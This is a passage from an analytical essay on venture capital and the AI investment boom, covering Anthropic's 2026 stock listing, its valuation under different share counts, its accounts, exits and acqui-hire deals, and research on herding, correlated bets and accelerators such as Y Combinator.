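Public buyers had a rougher start. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The following week they fell to $73.85, as technology shares fell generally. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The table gives each group's gain or loss at two of those prices.

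| Buyer | Price per share | At the late-November low ($73.85) | On 4 December ($114.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investor, June 2026 | about $59 | +25% | +94% |
| Buyer at the offer price | $83 | −11% | +38% |
| Buyer at the first day's close | $97.17 | −24% | +18% |
| Buyer at the first trade | $111.50 | −34% | +3% |

The private investors were ahead even at the low. Buyers at the first trade, many of them hedge funds that had missed out on shares at $83, needed two weeks to break even. The price rose 68% from its low to its high in under two weeks, although Anthropic had published no new results to explain the rise.

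Employees got their shares most cheaply. They held about 1.8 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron values the total at over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. A private company's headline valuation often overstates the value of its employees' common shares, but Anthropic's employees can now check theirs against a market price.

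### Why Anthropic has several market values

Cameron reports that Anthropic's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading and was $1.27 trillion at the close. The two figures use different share counts, so they can't be compared directly. The closing share price was 13% below the opening price.

According to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the listing and a private sale alongside it. That count excludes employees' options, restricted stock units (shares promised to employees who stay long enough) and other securities that could turn into shares. Including these gives a "fully diluted" count of about 18 billion.

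| Share price | Value of 13.09 billion shares | Value of 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $88.91 (end of first week) | $1.16 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $114.44 (4 December) | $1.50 trillion | $2.06 trillion |

Most press figures appear in this table. An exception is the $1.24 trillion at $78 a share in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Other reports gave $1.4 trillion for the same price. Bot Mutiny counted 15.9 billion shares because it added only the options and stock units listed in the offering summary. EconoTimes' June count of 16.94 billion, plus the roughly 1.1 billion new shares that Anthropic planned to sell, comes to 18 billion, or about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share.

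Buyers should generally use the larger share count. If employees exercised all their options, Anthropic would receive only about $5 billion for shares worth about $200 billion, so other shareholders would bear nearly the whole cost. At $83 a share, the larger count prices the company at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $1.1 trillion on the smaller one.

Reports of the sums raised also differ. Wheatley (2026), in *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*, gives more than $68 billion, which is the 825 million shares first planned at $83 each. Anthropic ended up selling 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the banks exercised an option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. A group of technology companies bought $26 billion more privately, making $119.5 billion. The two figures reported for SpaceX's listing, $75 billion and $86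 billion, differ by about 15%. Anthropic's option was also 15% of the shares first sold, so a similar option probably explains the gap.

### What the accounts support

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. The company also took $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which required no cash that quarter.

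Anthropic's net loss was far larger, about $104 billion over nine months. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can swap for shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the amount it would owe the lenders, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. This charge was $72.4 billion in the first half of the year alone, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The charge reflected the investors' gain, and no cash left the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, according to Sacra.

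Anthropic has a stronger business than Uber or WeWork had when their early investors sold, but buyers at this price are counting on several more years of very fast growth. If owners want 10% a year and cash payments grow by 5% a year forever, as in the earlier example, a $1.5 trillion company would have to pay out $75 billion next year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, was only $68 billion. Anthropic has also promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing, and that spending will be hard to cut if customers stop coming.

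Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, estimated how much a buyer's return depends on that growth. They assumed a price of $2 trillion and that revenue after next year would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, which carries forward the third quarter's slowdown, the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over ten years, less than a US government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, which follows from the slowest growth rate they measured in the filing, the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9%. At the offer price, which was about a quarter lower, each return would be roughly three percentage points higher.

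Buying at $83 could therefore have been reasonable, and so could refusing. Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor, doubts that such forecasts help at all. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), he suggests that analysts who arrive at $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably differ only in whether they assume growth of 3% or 3.5% forever. If he is right, shareholders have little to rely on except what other people will pay, and those are the conditions under which investors bid prices up in Harrison and Kreps's model.

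### Technology companies as buyers

Some of the largest buyers of AI companies also sell to them. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, and nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by those two and Microsoft. The buyers in the private sale at $83 were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a company linked to the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Anthropic is one of the biggest customers for AI chips.

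A supplier can gain from buying an overpriced stake without reselling it. Suppose a chip maker pays $1 billion for shares worth $800 million, and the startup spends it all on chips that it couldn't otherwise have afforded. If the chips cost $500 million to make, the chip maker earns $500 million on them and loses $200 million on the shares, for a net gain of $300 million. This isn't greater-fool buying, because the price makes sense for the chip maker, but it is weak evidence that the shares are worth $1 billion to anyone else.

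The arrangement also increases the supplier's risk. If demand for AI falls, the chip maker loses orders at the same time as its shares in the startup lose value, and its shareholders bear both losses.

### Public shareholders in other listings

SpaceX's listing valued it at $1.77 trillion. Its shares closed the first day at $160.95, fell by a third to $108.27 by 5 August, and had recovered to about $138 by mid-November, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. Anyone who bought at the first day's close was still down 14%. On 8 December, insiders will be free to sell up to 797.6 million more shares, worth about $110 billion at the November price. According to Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong's explanation of the internet crash, the price should fall when those shares become available if the most optimistic buyers already own as much as they want.

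Garfinkle reports mixed results for smaller technology listings by mid-November. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up about 52% since it listed, while Cerebras, which makes AI chips, was down about 45% and the design-software company Figma was down about 42%.

A public investor's return depends heavily on when they bought. Figma sold its shares at $33 in its July 2025 IPO, and they closed the first day of trading at $115.50. Someone who bought at that close paid three and a half times as much as the banks' favoured clients had paid the night before.

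Phillips looked at the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's onward and measured the returns for investors who bought at the first day's close. Six months later, Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were lower, and the chip designer Arm was higher. An investor who put $10,000 into each would have had $53,654 by then, compared with $64,110 from the S&P 500, and would not have caught up with the index until the third year.

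Rivian, which makes electric vehicles, accounts for most of the loss. Its buyers lost 77% in six months. The other five companies together returned about 3%, still less than the index, though six companies are too few to prove much. The result fits the greater-fool account better than anything in Anthropic's short history does, because the buyers who paid most, on the day of greatest excitement, did worst as a group. But the recovery by the third year also fits a simpler explanation, that the companies were sound and people paid too much in the first week.

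The opening jump is not a sign that the public was fooled. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that a 17% gain is about average for an American listing. At the first close, the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic and its shareholders had sold were worth about $16 billion more than the buyers had paid, which suggests the sellers could have charged more.

### Sales of whole companies

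Companies that raised money in the boom of 2021 have had to accept much lower prices. Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys software businesses, paid $1.28 billion in cash this year for Airtable, which makes database software. That was 89% less than the $11.7 billion at which investors valued Airtable in 2021. At the secondary market's 59% discount for such companies, it would have sold for $4.8 billion. Either Airtable's business did worse than most, or the secondary market's prices were too high.

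Airtable's buyers didn't all lose 89%, because the investors with the strongest liquidation preferences would have been repaid first. An employee who exercised options in 2021 could have lost everything. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, so even investors who valued Airtable honestly would have lost money.

Large technology companies have also hired startups' founders and key staff, and paid for licences to their technology, without buying the startups themselves. The startup passes most of the money to its shareholders, though who gets paid varies by deal.

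In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot, and paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. That was less than a fifth of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection nine months earlier. The Information reported that the most recent investors would still get back about 1.1 times what they had invested, and earlier ones about 1.5 times, much as a liquidation preference would have allowed.

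Google paid about $2.7 billion that August to license the technology of Character.AI, another chatbot company, and to rehire its founders. Investors who had bought in at a $1 billion valuation the year before reportedly received two and a half times their money. At the end of 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for a licence from Groq, a chip startup, and to hire most of its staff. Groq had been valued at $6.9 billion three months earlier.

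The money was shared least evenly in the Windsurf deal of July 2025. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence to the AI coding tool and hired its chief executive and about 40 others. TechCrunch reported that about half the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees didn't move to Google and at first expected little or nothing. Days later Cognition bought what was left of the company and promised that all the remaining employees would share in the proceeds.

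These deals let venture funds exit before the startups made a profit, as critics of venture capital would predict. But the greater-fool theory doesn't fit the buyers. Google can't resell Character.AI's founders, so the deal pays off only if their work improves Google's products. If Google paid too much, its shareholders lost the money.

### How few exits remain

The two giant listings have made the market for exits look healthier than it is. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle that without the largest listings, the value of exits in 2026 was as low as it has been every year since the pandemic. Most companies that listed were in health care, while the fast-growing technology companies that LPs were counting on for distributions mostly stayed private.

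PitchBook found that startups now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time than before, but use 74% more capital. The extra capital usually comes with a liquidation preference and more dilution, so a company has to sell for more before its founders and early investors do well. Zheng expects recent funds to end up worth less than their current marked-up values.

The world's backlog of unlisted unicorns was worth $5.3 trillion this autumn at the prices of their last funding rounds, according to PitchBook figures in 鲍's *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元*. The same article cites a finding by Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, that the 3,365 technology companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2025 were worth a total of $4.1 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. The comparison ignores inflation, and Anthropic has since left the backlog. Even so, funds can sell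 all of these holdings for cash at the recorded prices only if public investors and acquirers buy on a larger scale than ever before.

Ritter also doubts the recorded prices, because funds can keep a struggling company at its old value. Airtable's sale is an example of what can happen when somebody makes an offer. The shortage of buyers and the sales at large discounts are consistent with investors having relied on selling to a greater fool. But the shortage doesn't prove the companies are overpriced, since a good business can also go unsold while interest rates are high.

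### Do insiders sell at the buyers' expense?

David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, called Anthropic's listing a "cashout for Wall Street", but the offering doesn't support him. Of the $93.5 billion raised, $91.6 billion went to the company, and existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the offering. Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock, so most of those sales must have taken place outside the offering. The main test of Trainer's claim will come when the venture funds are free to sell.

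Insiders could profit at the public's expense by choosing when to list. Josh Lerner tested this in *Venture Capitalists and the Decision to Go Public* (1994), which followed 350 venture-backed biotechnology companies from 1978 to 1992. The companies tended to list when share prices in their industry were high and to raise money privately when prices were low. Those backed by experienced venture firms listed especially close to the peaks.

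Buyers at a peak are likely to be disappointed, so this evidence favours the critics, but it doesn't show that insiders knew the companies were poor. A founder who thinks the price is fair would still rather issue shares when it is high, because the company gives up a smaller stake for the same money. Waiting for a good price benefits all existing shareholders, including employees, and harms new shareholders only if the price is too high.

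Insiders can also profit after the listing. A venture fund often gives its LPs the shares of a listed company instead of selling them, and it doesn't have to announce this in advance. *Venture Capital Distributions* (Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, 1998) found that share prices had usually risen strongly before these distributions. Around the distribution date, the shares fell by about 2% more than the market, and in most tests they continued to underperform comparable shares over the next year.

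The 2% fall is about the same as the fall when an ordinary company announces that large shareholders are selling, so buyers seem to treat a distribution as mildly bad news. The poor results over the next year are more serious, because they suggest that the funds timed their distributions well and the market was slow to notice, but those results depended on which comparison Gompers and Lerner used. The pattern fits insiders who recognise a high price, and gives little support to the idea that they unload companies they know to be worthless.

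A newer analysis is less favourable to venture funds. Dan Gray of Odin, a platform for startup investors, reported in October 2026 that only eight of the 50 largest American venture-backed listings since 2014 have outperformed the Nasdaq-100 index (summarised in Retterath, 2026, *When to Sell, Next Wave in AI, the Follow-On Trap*). The counts were 14 of 50 for 1994 to 2006 and 22 of 50 for 2004 to 2016, though the periods overlap.

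Gray also tracked 386 venture stakes. Investors in companies that listed in 2014 first sold shares a median of 14.7 months after the listing. Since 2017 the median has been between 5.9 and 6.9 months, about when a standard six-month lock-up ends. About 80% of the venture-backed listings in his sample now let insiders sell before then if the share price passes a set level after the first results, up from none in 2016.

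Counting how many companies beat an index can make the buyers' results look worse than they were. Suppose investors put $1 into each of 50 companies, and eight return $5 each while the other 42 return 80 cents each. The investors end up with $73.60, a gain of 47%, although most of their investments lost money. Returns on young companies are often skewed like this, so most can trail an index even if buying all of them would have matched it. The Nasdaq-100 was also unusually hard to beat, because a few enormous technology companies pulled it up. These two points explain why the count would be low in every period, but not why it has dropped from 22 to eight.

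Companies now stay private for longer, which may account for part of the drop. If a company does most of its growing before it lists, private investors get most of the return, and the public buys a larger, slower-growing business. Public buyers would then have had bad luck or used poor judgement, but nobody would have deceived them. The longer wait would also help explain the funds' quick sales, since a fund that has held a company for ten years has LPs waiting for their money.

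The strongest evidence in defence of venture investors is older. In *Myth or Reality? The Long-Run Underperformance of IPOs* (1997), Alon Brav and Gompers compared 934 venture-backed listings from 1972 to 1992 with 3,407 listings that had no venture backing. They found that the poor long-run returns economists had attributed to newly listed shares in general came mostly from the smallest companies without venture backing. Venture-backed companies did better than the others when every company was weighted equally, and they didn't do significantly worse than similar companies that had been listed for longer.

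This is what we would expect if venture firms have a reputation to protect with buyers they sell to for decades. It doesn't contradict Lerner, because a company can list near a peak in its industry and still do as well afterwards as its listed rivals, whose shares fall from the same peak. The study ends in 1992, before the internet boom and long before the listings Gray counted. Venture-backed companies were then mostly small and listed within a few years of being founded, whereas Anthropic listed at more than a trillion dollars. The study is therefore better evidence that venture backing didn't harm buyers in ordinary times than that it protects them in a boom.

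### The dot-com comparison

Hedge funds are the professional investors most able to bet against an overpriced industry. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel tested whether they did so during the internet boom, using the shareholdings that large American fund managers must report every quarter. They found that hedge funds had put a larger share of their money into technology stocks than the market as a whole had. The funds also reduced their holdings of individual companies before the prices fell, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the crash.

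If the funds had simply believed in the internet, they would probably have held their shares and lost money like everybody else. Their timing fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which professionals stay in an overpriced market and try to sell before the others. It is the best evidence of greater-fool buying in these studies, but it comes from listed shares, and most of the venture funds that own AI companies can't sell so easily. The hedge funds that bought Anthropic at its first trade can, but the public record of their holdings doesn't yet cover what they did next.

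Many of the internet companies survived the collapse of their share prices. Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller studied internet startups that had sent their business plans to one American venture firm (*Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, 2007). Nearly half were still in business in 2004, four years after the crash. That survival rate is at least as good as those of other industries in their early days, such as cars and tyres. Startups that had raised venture money were no more likely to survive than those that hadn't.

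A company can survive and still be a bad investment. If it sold shares at $100 and they now trade at $10, the buyers have lost 90% of their money. Goldfarb and his co-authors argue that investors put too much into a few startups that all tried to grow as fast as possible, while many smaller businesses that could have made modest profits never got started. On this view, investors were right to bet on the internet but lost money because they paid too much and chose the wrong kind of company.

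Amazon is the best-known example of a sound company whose shares were overpriced. They fell by more than 90% between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, and took about ten years to recover. People who bought near the top and sold during the crash did as badly as if the business had failed, while those who kept their shares eventually made a great deal of money. A venture fund with a ten-year life, or an employee who needed the money for a house, might not have been able to wait.

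## Why small stakes favour many bets on one technology

Someone who was sure in 1999 that people would shop online still had to guess that Amazon would be the online shop to last. An investor can avoid that guess by buying a small stake in every company that might win, and accelerators come close to doing this. Y Combinator took 777 startups in the four batches from autumn 2025 to summer 2026, going by the batch sizes in Hamamoto's *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026* (2026). At $500,000 each, those stakes would have cost about $390 million.

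Most of these startups work on AI. If they succeed or fail together, a small stake in each protects an investor much less than the same number of stakes in unrelated companies would.

### The arithmetic of breadth

Suppose each startup has a 1% chance of becoming a great winner, close to the 1.4% of Y Combinator's older startups that had gone public. One investor puts $1.25 million into each of 20 startups, and another puts $125,000 into each of 200, so both invest $25 million. If the startups' outcomes are independent, the first investor's chance of backing no winners is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of backing at least one. The second investor's chance of backing none is only 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of backing at least one.

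The two investors earn the same on average, because the second can expect ten times as many winners but owns a tenth as much of each. Backing more startups makes the return more reliable, which matters a great deal to managers who will have to show limited partners a success before they can raise another fund.

The investor with 200 stakes also needs a bigger winner. If only one stake succeeds, it has to return 200 times its cost to cover them all, compared with 20 times for the investor with 20 stakes. In the earlier example, the accelerator's 7% stake would return more than 200 times its cost if the startup sold for $1 billion, but not if it sold for $500 million.

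### When the startups share one fate

Now suppose all the startups work on AI, and nobody knows yet whether AI will be a good business for startups. There is a 50% chance that it will, in which case each startup has a 2% chance of being a great winner. Otherwise none of them succeeds, perhaps because a few large companies keep all the profits. Each startup's overall chance of being a great winner is still 1%. But the chance that 200 stakes include at least one is 98% in the good case and zero in the bad one, or 49% overall.

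| Startups backed | Chance of a winner, independent fates | Chance of a winner, one shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

The startups' shared dependence on one technology makes little difference to an investor with 20 stakes, who would probably have missed a winner anyway. For an investor with 500, it is almost the only thing that matters. Adding more AI startups reduces the risk of choosing the wrong companies, but it cannot raise the chance of a winner above 50%, because the technology itself may fail. If the investor instead put 20 stakes into each of ten technologies, each with an independent 50% chance of working out, the chance of at least one winner would be 84%.

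General partners (GPs) have less reason than their LPs to mind if the startups share a fate. Suppose a winner returns 100 times its cost. The fund with 200 stakes of $125,000 then needs two winners to recover its $25 million, and it averages two whether or not the startups share a fate. If their fates are independent, the fund usually gets one, two or three winners, and the GPs' 20% carry averages about $1.3 million. If their fates are shared, the fund gets no winners half the time and an average of four the other half, and the carry averages $2.6 million. The fund's average return is the same in both cases, so the extra carry comes out of the LPs' share.

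An all-or-nothing fate is an extreme assumption. If each startup's chance of becoming a winner were 1.5% in good times for AI and 0.5% in bad times, 200 stakes would still include at least one winner 79% of the time. The products in Y Combinator's summer 2026 batch are also quite varied, and include an AI radiology practice, robots that inspect nuclear sites and a startup that trades hours of computing time. Some could gain from other AI companies' troubles. Understudy Labs, for example, helps customers move from the leading labs' models to ones they can run themselves. But Pinggy's *What Y Combinator Is Funding in 2026* (2026), a software company's count of startups in the public directory, lists four that are working on new kinds of data centre, and all four would suffer if demand for computing fell.

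Backing several startups at once may also make investors more optimistic about each one. *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2021) models this effect for investors who dislike not knowing the odds. In a simplified version, two startups are trying rival designs, exactly one of which will work, and the winner will be worth $100 million. An investor thinks the first design's chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and values every investment at the worst odds in that range. Either startup alone is worth $20 million to this investor. Together they are worth $100 million, because one of them must succeed, so the investor would pay up to $50 million for each.

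Dicks and Fulghieri use this effect to explain why innovation comes in waves, with high valuations and many listings once there are enough innovative companies to invest in. In the example, the pair is worth more because one startup succeeds when the other fails. Two startups that would both fail if AI disappointed can't offset each other's losses in this way.

### Why missing a winner costs more than backing a failure

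An accelerator that backs a failure loses $125,000. If it turns down a startup that later sells for $1 billion, it misses the $35.84 million that the stake in the earlier example was worth. Leaving aside the $375,000 part of Y Combinator's deal, the accelerator should accept any startup with more than about a 0.35% chance of such a sale. A seven-year wait and a 15% annual return elsewhere raise the threshold to about 0.9%, which is still low enough to let in many startups that look unpromising.

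Venture firms face the same imbalance with larger sums. According to slides from a talk by Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, 85% of venture returns come from 10% of investments.

Places are limited, however. Sherwood News' *Y Combinator, tech’s unicorn builder extraordinaire* reports that Y Combinator accepted less than 1% of applicants to its winter 2024 batch. With a hundred applicants for each place, taking a weak startup can mean rejecting a stronger one, so the accelerator should choose the best applicants rather than everyone above the 0.9% threshold. The low threshold is a better reason to accept larger batches than to choose carelessly. It may help to explain why Y Combinator's batches grew from eight companies in the first to 236 in summer 2026.

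The fear of missing a winner also draws investors towards one technology, because its successes arrive together and an investor who skips it risks missing several winners rather than just one. In the shared-fate example, an investor who avoids AI will look wise half the time. The other half of the time, rivals who each backed 200 AI startups will have four winners on average, and the investor will have missed them all.

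### Following other investors

Managers who worry about how they compare with their rivals may also copy them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager can have good reason to imitate others and ignore private information if clients judge the manager's skill from the results. They call this inefficient for society because the ignored information could have led to better investments.

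Their reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers all read the evidence in the same way and are right 70% of the time, while unskilled managers are only guessing. A first manager decides to invest in AI. A second manager then decides whether to do the same, and the clients later find out which choice was right. If the clients assume that both managers acted on their own opinions, they should put these odds on the second manager being skilled:

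| Second manager's choice | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager | 64% | 53% |
| Different from the first manager | 47% | 20% |

In this example, a second manager who was wrong along with the first looks more skilled than one who was right alone. Two skilled managers never disagree, so any disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is guessing. Investing in AI is therefore better for the second manager's reputation, whatever they privately think of it.

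Sensible clients would notice this, stop treating agreement as a sign of skill, and keep their estimate at the initial 50%. But if they still took a lone dissenter's choice at face value, their estimate for the dissenter would be 47% at best, so the second manager would still copy the first.

The example relies on skilled managers all seeing the same thing, which Scharfstein and Stein thought was essential to herding. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it generally isn't. Clients think better of a manager who turns out to be right. Once the first manager's decision has made AI look more likely to be a good investment, a second manager with mildly discouraging information will usually still think investing is more likely to prove right, and so better for their reputation. Managers can therefore herd even if nobody shares the blame.

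The theory fits venture funds in that LPs may wait ten years for cash and often can't tell skill from luck even then. It fits less well on payoffs, because a manager in the example is only right or wrong, whereas a venture investor who is right alone buys at a low price and may earn a hundred times the money. After such a return, few LPs would mind that nobody else had wanted the shares. Herding is also hard to detect, because funds that buy AI startups to protect their reputations look much like funds that have each studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion.

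### Cheap tests and hot markets

Investors can afford to back many startups when it costs little to find out which ones work. Suppose a startup needs $11 million and has a one in ten chance of being worth $60 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. An investor who pays everything at the start loses $5 million on average. If the first $1 million is enough to show whether the idea works, the investor pays the other $10 million only when the startup will succeed, and gains $4 million on average. If the test costs $6 million of the $11 million, the investor still loses $500,000 on average.

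Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe this kind of staged funding as experimentation. They argue that it is especially valuable for startups because nobody can tell at the start which few will succeed.

Cloud computing made many of these tests much cheaper. From 2006, a startup could rent servers from Amazon by the hour instead of buying its own. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital*, found that investors responded by increasingly using a "spray and pray" approach, giving a little money and limited supervision to more startups and being more likely to abandon each one. In a 2013 draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation*, they also reported that many of the teams were young and unproven, and that the pattern was strongest in the industries where starting a company had become cheapest.

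This approach also shifted investment toward ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply. Ewens and colleagues found that complex technologies, whose early tests cost more and are less informative, received a smaller share. The $11 million example shows why, since its two startups have the same total cost, odds and prize, but only the one with the cheap test gets funded.

Small investments in many companies work very well for AI startups that rent an existing model and build a product on it, because two founders can have customers within weeks, but they don't suit a lab that wants to train a new kind of system and may need a billion dollars before anyone knows whether the idea works. Hamamoto thinks AI has widened what small teams can attempt. The median team in the summer 2026 batch had two people, and some of these teams plan to build robot factories or floating nuclear data centres.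 An investment of $500,000 isn't enough to test a nuclear data centre.

Hot markets also seem to encourage riskier bets. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that venture-backed startups first funded when investors were very active were more likely to go bankrupt than those first funded in quieter times. But the hot-market startups that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations to those patents. Rhodes-Kropf explained the pattern to MIT Sloan by saying that in hot times, investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, plus some more radical projects.

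The surviving startups were more innovative, which suggests that the boom did more than lower investors' standards. The pattern was strongest among the most experienced venture firms, so naive newcomers are unlikely to explain it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that the extra money itself caused the shift towards novel ideas by making experiments cheaper to fund.

However, a high first-day valuation may reflect the buyers more than the business, as the recent listings of technology companies showed, and patents measure novelty rather than profit. The results therefore suggest that hot markets produce more unusual companies, some of them very successful, but they do not show that investors earned more. Investors usually pay higher prices in these markets and lose money on more failures, so their returns could easily have been lower.

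### What accelerators do for startups

An accelerator with hundreds of small stakes can't give any startup much individual attention, but its programme may still help. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (2020), Sandy Yu found that companies that had been through accelerators raised less money, and closed earlier and more often, than similar companies that hadn't.

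Yu interprets this seemingly poor record as a sign that the programmes work, because founders get feedback from mentors and investors sooner and those with bad ideas give up before they have spent as much. The accelerator companies that closed had also raised less than other companies that closed. An investor with stakes in many startups would want bad ideas to be dropped early like this. The other explanation is that accelerators attract weaker startups, in ways that Yu's matching couldn't correct for.

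*Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2020) dealt with that problem more directly by comparing startups that got into accelerators with ones that had narrowly missed a place, which should have been nearly as good. It found that accelerators did help startups develop, though not every programme did, and that the help came mainly through learning. Founders had to consult many mentors, customers and other founders in a short time before they settled on a plan, and often discovered that their first idea was wrong. The study found less support for the idea that accelerators only pick good startups or lend them a famous name.

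Both studies predate the years when AI startups filled accelerator batches, but if their findings still hold, accelerators improve each startup's odds as well as adding more startups. Good advice can help an AI startup find a better product, but it can't make AI as a whole more profitable, so it doesn't reduce the risk that AI startups share.

### How much of each batch is AI

AI quickly became the main focus of startups at Y Combinator. In *What We Can Learn From AI Startups in Y Combinator's Latest Batch*, Palazzolo counted 134 AI startups, more than 60% of the batch, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier batches. Most of the 134 used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Sherwood News found AI tags on 64% of the startups in the winter 2024 batch, while Y Combinator itself put the share at "at least 50%".

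In one count of the summer 2025 batch, 154 of 170 startups (91%) were in AI. According to Hamamoto, the directory listed only 166 startups for that batch by August 2026, so the exact share depends on the date of the count.

For summer 2026, Pinggy found that 145 of 208 startups, or 70%, had an AI tag. Eleven of the 208 belonged to later batches, and more summer startups joined the directory afterwards. In Hamamoto's later list of 236, 77 companies are tagged "AI" and 76 "Artificial Intelligence". If none has both tags, the total is 153, or 65%. The list gives the AI share as about a third because it counts the two tags separately.

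The apparent fall from 91% to 70% may not mean that Y Combinator has become less interested in AI. Founders choose the tags, and Pinggy notes that many startups without an AI tag still depend on AI. The count of 154 may have included such startups.

Crypto, the previous fashion, never made up nearly as large a share of Y Combinator's startups as AI does. Sherwood News counted 33 crypto startups there in 2022, crypto's peak year. A single programme could then take nearly 400 startups, so crypto made up less than a tenth of the companies. There was only one crypto startup in winter 2024, and Pinggy found three in 2026. An accelerator can therefore drop a technology quickly, but it keeps the stakes it has already bought.

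Y Combinator's whole portfolio is more varied than its latest batches because it includes older companies. Its directory listed 1,441 AI startups among more than 5,000 companies in May 2026, or under 29% (Y Combinator, 2026). The accelerator has thus spread its bets over twenty years of changing technologies, but an LP that joined only its most recent fund has much less protection.

### Founders' own choices and a real advance

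Y Combinator can only accept startups that apply, and founders may be choosing AI themselves. Hamamoto treats a batch as hundreds of separate judgements about where the opportunities are, and writes that when independent founders choose the same area, "something is usually there". But these founders are less independent than this suggests, because nearly three quarters of them are in San Francisco, they read the same news, and they know which startups got funded last time.

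Y Combinator also makes the final selection. If a batch is 70% AI, the accelerator may have chosen without regard to subject from a pool in which 70% of applicants were in AI, or it may have accepted AI applicants at more than five times the rate of everyone else from a pool in which only 30% were. Only the figures for rejected applicants could show which happened.

There is some evidence that founders don't simply follow the accelerator's wishes. Y Combinator publishes a list of ideas it would like to fund. Pinggy compared the 13 subjects on the autumn 2026 list with the startups already in Y Combinator's directory and found plenty in seven subjects but very few in the other six, including crypto and consumer products. If founders were only trying to please Y Combinator, those six should have had more startups. This isn't a strict test, because the list was for the next batch, and Y Combinator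 may have received crypto applications and rejected them.

The other rival explanation is that AI really is a much better opportunity, in which case putting most of the money there could be sensible even with the shared risk. Suppose AI startups have a 3% chance of great success half the time and none the other half, an average of 1.5%. Suppose startups in other industries have an independent 0.5% chance each. The choice for an investor with 200 stakes is then:

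| Portfolio | Average number of winners | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI startups | 3 | 50% |
| 100 AI, 100 others | 2 | 68% |
| 200 others | 1 | 63% |

An investor who wants the most winners on average should back only AI startups. One who most needs to avoid ending up with nothing should prefer the mixture, which carries less of that risk than either of the other two portfolios. A real advance therefore justifies leaning towards AI, perhaps heavily, but an investor who owns nothing else gives up some protection against ending up with nothing.

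Anthropic's sales were twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is good evidence that the advance is real. Small companies have succeeded too. GR Angel, a partnership that has invested in more than 53 startups since 2025, 42 of them from Y Combinator, has had one exit so far. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that this startup's annual recurring revenue grew from about $100,000 to $7 million in a year, and that a large AI lab then bought it. Dominguez is a partner at GR Angel, so he had reason to mention the success.

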